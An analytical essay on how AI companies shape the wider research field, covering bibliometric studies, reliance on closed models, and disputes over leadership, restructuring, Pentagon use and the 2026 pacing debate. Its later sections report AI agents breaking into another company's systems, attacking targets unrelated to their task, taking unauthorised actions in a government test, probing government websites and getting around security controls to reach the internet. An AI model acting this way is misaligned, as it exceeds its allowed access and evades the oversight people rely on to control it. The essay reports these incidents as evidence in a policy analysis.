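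Labs have a commercial reason to require fewer human approvals of their agents' work. Anthropic has found that sessions with Claude spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. A lab could get more research from the same agents by removing some of those waits, and would worry that its rivals might do so first. The resources that an agent can use without permission would then matter as much as its formal role. An agent with its own compute budget could start research that nobody had asked for, much as OpenAI's engineers did with the first versions of Codex. Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the work, but has not yet specified which ones.

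## How far companies shape the wider research field

Most people who publish AI research do not work at a frontier lab and could, in principle, study questions that the labs neglect. To find out whether companies influence these outsiders too, researchers have mostly used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors, funding statements and citations. Their estimates of the share of AI papers with ties to companies range from about a tenth to nearly four fifths.

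Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. An author's affiliation shows only that a company employee took part. An acknowledgement of company funding shows that a company helped pay for the work, but not that it chose the question. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, and researchers who also repeat its phrases have probably taken up some of its ideas. The best evidence of influence over a research agenda would be that researchers studied a topic they would otherwise have left alone.

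### Who builds the models and writes the papers

Companies working alone built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone built one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the same report, companies account for only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68 percent for universities. A company could lead at the frontier while writing a small part of the literature, because the two counts cover different work. The model count uses a list from Epoch AI, whose curators pick models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. The publication count covers about 258,000 works in English, from medical imaging to robotics, and the shares exclude works whose authors' affiliations are unknown.

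By 2022, companies had replaced universities as the main builders of state-of-the-art AI models. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) counted 25 from industry teams that year and two from academic teams.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined author affiliations on 20,549 papers presented at two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, and found that 1,919 of them, about 9 percent, had authors from both industry and academia. The proportion began to rise around 2017 and has fallen since about 2020. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba took part in the most joint papers, and eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. Google took part in only 57. The study is therefore better evidence about Chinese computer science than about the American frontier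 labs.

In most years, about 80 percent of the joint papers had an academic as first author. In AI the first author usually writes the paper, so universities seem to have led the writing. But they may not have chosen the research questions, since a doctoral student can write up a project that a company supervisor proposed.

Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether company involvement affected a paper's content. They trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. It was right 61 percent of the time on a sample with equal numbers of each, where guessing would be right about half the time. They conclude that the content hardly differs. This result is consistent with companies leaving their academic partners free to choose their topics, but also with companies influencing the whole field, since papers without company authors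 would then have moved in the same direction.

### Company money

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. It found corporate ties, through either affiliations or funding, in 43 percent of the papers from 2008 and 2009 and 79 percent of those from 2018 and 2019.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found far lower figures by counting only the funding that authors acknowledged. Among 49,811 papers from ten conferences between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent acknowledged company funding. The yearly share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

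| Study | Papers | What counts as a company tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 highly cited papers from two conferences | An author's employer or funding | 43% in 2008–09, 79% in 2018–19 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 from two conferences | Company and academic authors on the same paper | 9% in 2010–23 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 from ten conferences | Acknowledged funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
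| Stanford HAI | About 258,000 publications | Affiliation with a company | 11.5% in 2024 |

These results are compatible. Papers with company ties tend to attract more citations, so a sample of highly cited papers will contain more of them than the literature as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas also had no data for NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences. Their figure leaves out funding that authors forgot to mention and help that involves no grant, such as free computing time. A paper by a company's own employees may also acknowledge no outside funding, which would put it among the 40 percent of papers that Gnewuch and Ruas class as unfunded, even though a company paid for all of it.

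The fall after 2020 is also ambiguous. Companies may have funded less academic work, or they may have published more of their research on their own websites, where a survey of conferences would miss it.

Missing data cause a different problem in studies of professors. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched websites and CVs for grants or awards from large technology companies. They found that 77 professors had received company money at some point, 72 apparently had not, and 118 had published too little information to tell. Anyone reporting the result has to decide what to do with those 118:

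- Leaving them out gives 77 of 149, or 52 percent.
- Assuming that none of them had company money gives 77 of 267, or 29 percent.
- Assuming that all of them did gives 195 of 267, or 73 percent.

If the known cases are correct, the true share of professors who have received company money must lie between 29 and 73 percent. The 52 percent figure holds only if the unknown professors resemble the known ones, which is doubtful because company funding is easier to confirm than to rule out. A single line on a website can show that a professor won a Google award, but only a full CV can suggest that they never did. Professors without company money are therefore more likely to be classed as unknown. If a quarter of the unknown professors had received company money, the overall share would be 40 percent.

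These 267 people work in every branch of computer science. Of the 135 who work on AI, 48 had received company money, 35 had not, and the rest could not be determined. That is 58 percent of known cases, but the share of all 135 could be anywhere from 36 to 74 percent, depending on the 52 unknown cases. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 known cases had received company money, also 58 percent. Companies had funded ethics researchers about as often as other AI professors, which gives little support to the suspicion that they single out potential critics. With only 33 known cases, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

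Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco, and the council's lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files. There has been no such release in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need money will adapt their questions to what a company is likely to support, whatever the company intends. They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research.

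Google itself has used a similar argument, questioning a non-profit critic's work because Google's rival Oracle funded the group. Researchers also adapt to grant-makers' calls for proposals, so company grants probably have some effect. But Abdalla and Abdalla counted awards from any point in a career and did not check what the professors studied before and after receiving them. Their count gives a lower limit on how many professors companies had an opportunity to influence.

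### Citations and borrowed ideas

Other researchers cite company-funded work more than its volume would suggest. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding.

Some of their other figures are less reliable. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or non-profit funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers, so the threshold for high impact differed between the groups. Company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, which means that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. The larger public and non-profit group had an h-index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to count.

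The type of funding explains less than 2 percent of the variation in citations, not the 13.3 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas state. They found a correlation of 0.133, and the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation.

Company-funded papers are not unusually insular either, despite the "greater insularity" in the study's full title. They cited other company-funded work about 2 percentage points more than papers in general did. The margin was larger for publicly funded papers citing publicly funded work and for unfunded papers citing unfunded work.

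*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities, using a sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The study divided credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities produced more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

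A few famous papers account for much of these citation totals. Strauss and colleagues point out that their data are missing the citations to one OpenAI paper, on training language models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including them would have raised OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to more than 30,000.

Companies' presence among the most cited papers may now be falling. Stanford HAI found that companies alone wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although they built nearly all the notable models. Part of the drop comes from classification, because papers that companies wrote with universities are counted separately. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024. The leading labs have also become more secretive, and their most influential work may increasingly reach other researchers as products rather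 than papers.

A citation may only acknowledge a useful tool. PyTorch, a software library that Meta created, attracts citations from people who work on all sorts of subjects. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to get closer to ideas by tracing phrases from one abstract to another in 166,455 papers. They calculated what they call a sticking factor for each phrase:

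sticking factor = papers that cite a paper containing the phrase and also use it themselves ÷ all papers that cite a paper containing the phrase

Among papers that cite work mentioning a phrase, the sticking factor is the share that also use the phrase. The researchers calculated it separately for phrases in papers by academics, by large technology companies and by both together. For example, if 200 papers cite company papers that mention "transfer learning" and 60 of those 200 also use the phrase, the sticking factor is 0.30. If 500 papers cite academic papers that mention it and 100 of those 500 use it, the factor is 0.20, even though more papers picked up the phrase from academics.

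Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, in how readily phrases spread from papers by academics and by large technology companies. But when they compared the same phrase in both kinds of paper, it spread more readily from company papers. They conclude that talk of companies dominating AI research is too simple. Academics produced far more of the ideas, while companies seem to have been better at spreading the ones they took up.

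Their method can't show that the company paper was responsible. A researcher who repeats "transfer learning" may have cited ten papers that use it, and each paper's affiliation gets credit. The 251 phrases that spread most strongly also included some that were not ideas, such as "paper" and "results". Almost 98 percent of the sample was purely academic, and about 0.5 percent came from large technology companies alone. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the findings are best read as a description of the field up to then.

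### Has research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) directly measured how varied the topics of AI research were. They took AI papers up to August 2020 from an online archive of 1.84 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics.

One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics, multiplies the two topics' shares of research by each other and by the distance between them, and adds up the results. Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. If each has half the research, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If one grows to 90 percent, the index falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07. Another measure, named after the economist Martin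 Weitzman, uses only the distances, so a field can still score as diverse even if hardly anyone works on its less popular topics.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks and needs a lot of data and compute. They did less work on other AI methods, on ethical and social effects, and on applications in areas such as health.

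The study draws on the economics of innovation to argue for preserving variety in research. A researcher who works on the leading method gets results and recognition now, while someone who works on an alternative forgoes those early rewards to maintain a fallback that benefits everyone. Companies have even more reason to favour methods that will soon produce something they can sell. Deep learning was itself once a neglected alternative. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but it became practical only in the 2010s, with more data and with chips originally designed for video games.

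Another explanation for the narrowing is that academics moved to the same methods as companies because those methods worked better than the alternatives. Deep learning's great progress since 2020 makes this more plausible. If this is right, the field still risks neglecting something useful, but companies did not cause the shift merely by wanting it.

The reaction to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a more specific example of academics following a company. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 percent of the conference's papers. Part of that rise reflects the growth of the conference. BERT's release clearly gave researchers a new subject, but it is less clear what they would have done otherwise. Some would probably have studied another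 language model.

### Research on company models

Research has become much more dependent on company models since then. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to list every AI model appearing in 74,029 papers on language research, published between 2018 and June 2026. They checked 100 of the papers by hand and found the list about 95 percent accurate. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8 percent used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. (A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it requests.) OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of the papers that used any of the three companies' closed models.

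A company can withdraw a closed model at any time. About 72 percent of the papers with closed models used at least one version that its owner had marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34 percent used one that was no longer available by then. All the closed models that 1,348 papers used from the three companies were unavailable, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Only 14 percent of model mentions gave the exact version. Dong and colleagues cite another team that tried to reproduce 85 studies based on OpenAI's models and could not fully reproduce any of them.

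This gives companies power over whether others can check a result. It is harder to show from the same figures that companies influence which questions researchers choose, because Dong and colleagues count any use of a model. Their count would include both a linguist who uses GPT-4 to label sentences and a researcher who studies why GPT-4 makes a certain kind of mistake. The linguist depends on OpenAI for a tool but may have chosen the subject years earlier, while the other researcher is studying something OpenAI created.

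Researchers also have alternatives. Just over half of the papers since 2023 used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep even if its maker later withdraws it. But companies built most of the popular ones. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found that nearly all papers at one major language conference used a pre-trained model and that industry had produced nearly all of those models. It warned that this might push academic research in the same direction as the companies' own.

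Half of the open-weight models that academics used had no more than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them small enough to run on modest equipment. Academics can learn a lot from models of that size, but some questions arise only with the largest models, and outsiders can study only what companies let them see of those.

Unequal access to compute divides universities from one another as well as from companies. In a 2020 study of 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed described a "compute divide" that separated companies and their elite university partners from everyone else. More recently, Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unequally institutions share the research that uses each type of model. The index is 0 if every institution has an equal share and approaches 1 if one has it all. Publishing is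 very unequal anyway, and the index has stayed near 0.81 for the small language models common before ChatGPT. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, which universities often have to run on their own chips.

For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026. Their use is now spread across institutions almost as evenly as that of the older models, probably because universities can pay per request and don't need expensive equipment. Closed models may therefore reduce inequality among universities while making all of them more dependent on three companies.

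### What company safety papers leave out

Companies could also influence the field by neglecting some subjects. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers in their sample as research on safety and reliability. Company papers concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. The universities were more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues searched all 9,439 papers for high-risk subjects that arise once people use AI products, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with any of them. The researchers blame commercial incentives, because a company that published evidence of harm could lose customers or face lawsuits, and a belief that the greatest danger comes from future models acting on their own.

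However, the figure for universities was only 6 percent, and academics have no products to protect. Something besides the profit motive must therefore discourage this research. Strauss and colleagues suggest a likely cause, which is that only the companies have records of how people use their products. If so, companies limit academic research on these subjects by withholding data, whether or not they influence what academics want to study.

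Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much as the universities on false statements and coding errors, which make a product less useful, but less than half as much on medical settings and on misinformation. This pattern fits a commercial explanation better than the overall totals do, but it rests partly on very small numbers, since the companies had only nine papers on medical settings and eight on misinformation.

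The search was crude because it counted a paper as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. It could therefore miss a paper about diagnosing patients. Counting papers also leaves out research that companies did but didn't publish.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. The largest group, 39 percent, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 24 percent were about understanding models' internal workings, which had less obvious commercial value at the time. None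 of the papers addressed the risks of many AI systems interacting, or ways to limit the harm from a model its developer does not trust.

These figures are now out of date, but the study's purpose is still relevant. Delaney and colleagues wanted governments and philanthropists to avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. A funder that takes this advice spends its money on whatever companies have left out, so their choices determine its own.

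### Influence or selection?

A company can look influential without changing what other researchers study. If it hires people who already work on promising topics, its papers will be ahead of the field, and academics who reach the same topics later will seem to be following it. If it gives grants to professors whose work it already likes, the recipients will share its interests even if none of them changed direction. Companies and universities may also respond to the same outside event, as when cheaper chips made large neural networks practical for both.

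Counts of affiliations, grants and citations cannot distinguish between these possibilities, nor can Klinger and colleagues' comparison of topics. Some other studies narrow them down. Strauss and colleagues allowed for differences in subject and still found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 percent, so companies' success is not just a result of working on popular subjects. But they did not allow for compute or for how well known the authors already were. Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrase in company and academic papers, which removes differences between ideas but not other differences between the papers.

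Studies that track changes over time provide better evidence. Some compare professors' work before and after they leave for industry, but those professors may already have been changing direction. The most convincing case so far is Furman and Teodoridis's study of the Kinect, the games accessory that led researchers to topics further from their earlier work, an effect Microsoft apparently did not intend. The company did not choose the researchers who adapted the Kinect, so it can't have picked people who were already moving toward those topics.

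The release of BERT may have worked the same way, but this is harder to prove. Interest in language models was already growing when Google released BERT, and almost everyone in the field could download it. There is therefore no obvious group of similar researchers without access to compare against, which makes it hard to tell what the others would have studied without BERT.

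## When the parties disagreed: whose wishes prevailed

Open disputes can show whose wishes prevail more directly than counts of papers and grants, and Dahl's method of studying power relies on them. For each dispute, an observer should record:

- what each party wanted, using statements it made before anyone knew the outcome
- who had the right to decide
- what each party could withhold from the others
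- whose wishes the outcome matched, and how closely
- whether research itself was at stake, or only release, use or ownership

Early statements matter because people often say afterwards that they had hoped for the result they got. The procedure can be applied to five of the most prominent disputes from 2023 to 2026.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman, whom they removed as chair, resigned the same day. The directors had the right to do this, because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company and so they did not answer to its investors.

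Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to employ Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, then signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of those four directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

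The directors did win some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat and agreed to an outside investigation. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

It is harder to say whether staff or Microsoft brought Altman back, because both wanted him to return and each made the other's threat more credible. The employees could leave together because Microsoft would hire them, and Microsoft's offer would have meant little if they had refused it. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The staff letter shows how much power employees had when nearly all of them agreed, had somewhere else to go and stood to lose money if the company collapsed. They might have had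 much less power in a dispute over which experiments to run, because they would probably have disagreed with one another.

The dispute was about who led the company, although it may have affected research later. Most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's compute shortage worsened afterward.

### OpenAI's restructuring, December 2024 to May 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit would own shares in the new company but no longer control it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, but OpenAI's board refused. In April twelve former employees filed a brief in the lawsuit, arguing that the non-profit's control was essential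 to the mission.

OpenAI's board had the right to propose a new structure, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could go to court to protect a charity's assets. Even a delay would have been costly, because part of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, and said it had done so after talks with both attorneys general. The attorneys general allowed a revised version to go ahead on 28 October 2025. OpenAI gave the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a release. It also agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board, though the chair could attend board meetings as an observer.

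Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

OpenAI's leaders and investors got most of what they wanted, which was a company that could raise money on ordinary terms. The attorneys general kept the non-profit in control. Musk got neither the assets nor a ruling in his favour. His lawsuit may have strengthened the attorneys general's position by making the original plan riskier for OpenAI, but their talks with the company were private, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit mattered.

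The safety committee can also require safety measures, which gives it some influence over safety work. None of the main conditions reserved compute for safety research, limited the pace of development or named a research topic.

### Anthropic's withdrawn models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The company clearly wanted the models available, since it had already released them. But the department had legal authority over exports, and Anthropic had few ways to resist quickly, because a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days the withdrawal lasted.

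The government prevailed at first. The restoration may have happened because officials obtained the changes they wanted, decided that the models were safe enough, or gave in to pressure from customers. Determining which would require a full record of the terms, including anything Anthropic promised in return, because the dates alone are not enough.

OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without needing an order, according to Lawfare. A list of open disputes would omit this case, but it may be better evidence of the government's power than the conflict with Anthropic.

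Both cases concerned release. Export controls could also affect research, because American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A lab with many foreign researchers would struggle to develop a model if some of them needed a licence to work on it. Anthropic's training records for those 19 days would show whether the June order had any such effect.

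### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides stated their positions publicly before the outcome.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Hegseth announced the designation, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI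 reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its contract contained similar protections.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

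Neither side got what it wanted. The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost a customer. Resource dependence theory helps explain why neither gave way, since each could manage without the other. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. The contract's maximum value would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The designation could have cost Anthropic far more by frightening other customers and investors, but investors kept funding the company.

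The dispute was about the use of Claude, but it had two possible consequences for research. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might have had to train a version of Claude without its usual limits. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect researchers, because labs use alignment research to work out how to train models to refuse certain requests. If a lab's influence over its models counts as a security risk, the government could penalise the lab for the results of that research, though it still could not tell the lab what to study instead.

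### The pacing debate, July to December 2026

Only the fifth dispute was directly about research. It was over pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development, even if other developers did not, unless it could put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially revised the policy on 24 February 2026. Its main justification was that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

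In July employees of several labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, rather than asking their employers to slow down.

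Some signatories already had considerable power over the pace. They included Amodei; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who together rank OpenAI's research projects. They were asking for help to do together what each could partly have done alone. Another signatory, John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

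The signatories of the 2026 letter made no threat and addressed a government that had not promised to act, whereas the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter threatened to resign and made a demand the directors could grant within days. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter within hours, which gave it prestige but left staff little to win from the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Early accounts had suggested that Anthropic saw no need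 to pause.

Some people in the industry credited the staff letter for the pauses. The incidents are an equally good explanation, because they happened at about the same time and could have led the companies to pause anyway. OpenAI's next pause favours this explanation, because there was no new staff letter before it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites.

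### A resignation, and nine hours of agreement

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic too. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A lab with thousands of employees loses little when one researcher leaves, and the departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 had not restored the team's compute. But Coxon's warning came when politicians were already worried about AI and congressional elections were less than two months away.

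A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence:

- At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei's essay appeared.
- About an hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown.
- At 12.30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
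- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that the details needed working through.

Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei gave two other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

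Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that needed studying. Current models do show it, and he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

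The essay proposed three steps. The first was for each lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this, because competition law restricts some agreements between rivals. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei wrote that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

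Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Musk and Hassabis set no dates or limits in their endorsements.

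The US government did not take up the staff's request. Trump told reporters later in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. The White House accord that followed set deadlines for safety controls but no limit on pace.

### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a federal law and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including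 several of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens.

| Step | Who has to agree | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Work has begun |
| Delay of pretraining from November to January | Anthropic | Under way |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Until its tools for detecting misuse improve |
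| 14-day wait before a new model helps with capability research | Anthropic | Experiment |
| Transfer of staff to safety and security | Anthropic | Under way |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Other companies, with government support | Proposal |
| A longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days | Congress | Proposal |
| Power to block training or release of models that fail tests | Congress | Proposal |
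| Limits agreed with China | Governments | Proposal |

Parekh notes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Most of them still change the research. Moving senior capability researchers changes what the lab works on, and delaying pretraining changes when new capabilities arrive. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) focuses on the pause in releases, which need not slow research.

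A six-week delay probably has a modest effect on pace. If Anthropic made no progress during the delay and worked for the other 46 weeks of the year at the speed METR had estimated, about twice that of a year earlier, it would still average about 1.8 times the earlier speed (2 × 46/52). The actual loss would be smaller, because staff can improve existing models and prepare the next training run while they wait.

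The company's 14-day waiting period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If a lab trained a model that advanced the frontier every three months, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers without the newest model about 15 percent of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise that to between 66 and 99 percent.

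Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wanted limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI could surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a lab crossed each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Limits that can change are indeed hard to enforce unless somebody other than the lab decides when to raise them. OpenAI's pauses are firmer evidence that it was willing to slow down. In September, OpenAI delayed training after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

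The other labs show less sign of a change. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin. Neither Google DeepMind nor Musk's SpaceXAI is known to have delayed training because of the September appeal.

### Could one lab slow down?

Amodei and the signatories of the staff letter say that competition prevents any single lab from slowing down much. Their critics reply that the labs could slow down but choose not to. A small model helps show where they disagree: two labs each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers, which are invented, measure how much a lab values each outcome.

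| What happens | Value to this lab |
|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 |
| This lab races and the other slows down | 3 |
| Both race | 2 |
| This lab slows down and the other races | 0 |

With these values, a lab prefers to slow down if the other does. If it estimates the chance of that as *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than two thirds. Embedded evaluators might be enough to produce a slowdown here, because they could assure each lab that its rival was keeping its word.

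If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each lab would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Both would race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by slowing down together. Evaluators alone would not solve this. The labs would need an enforceable agreement or a law that penalized racing.

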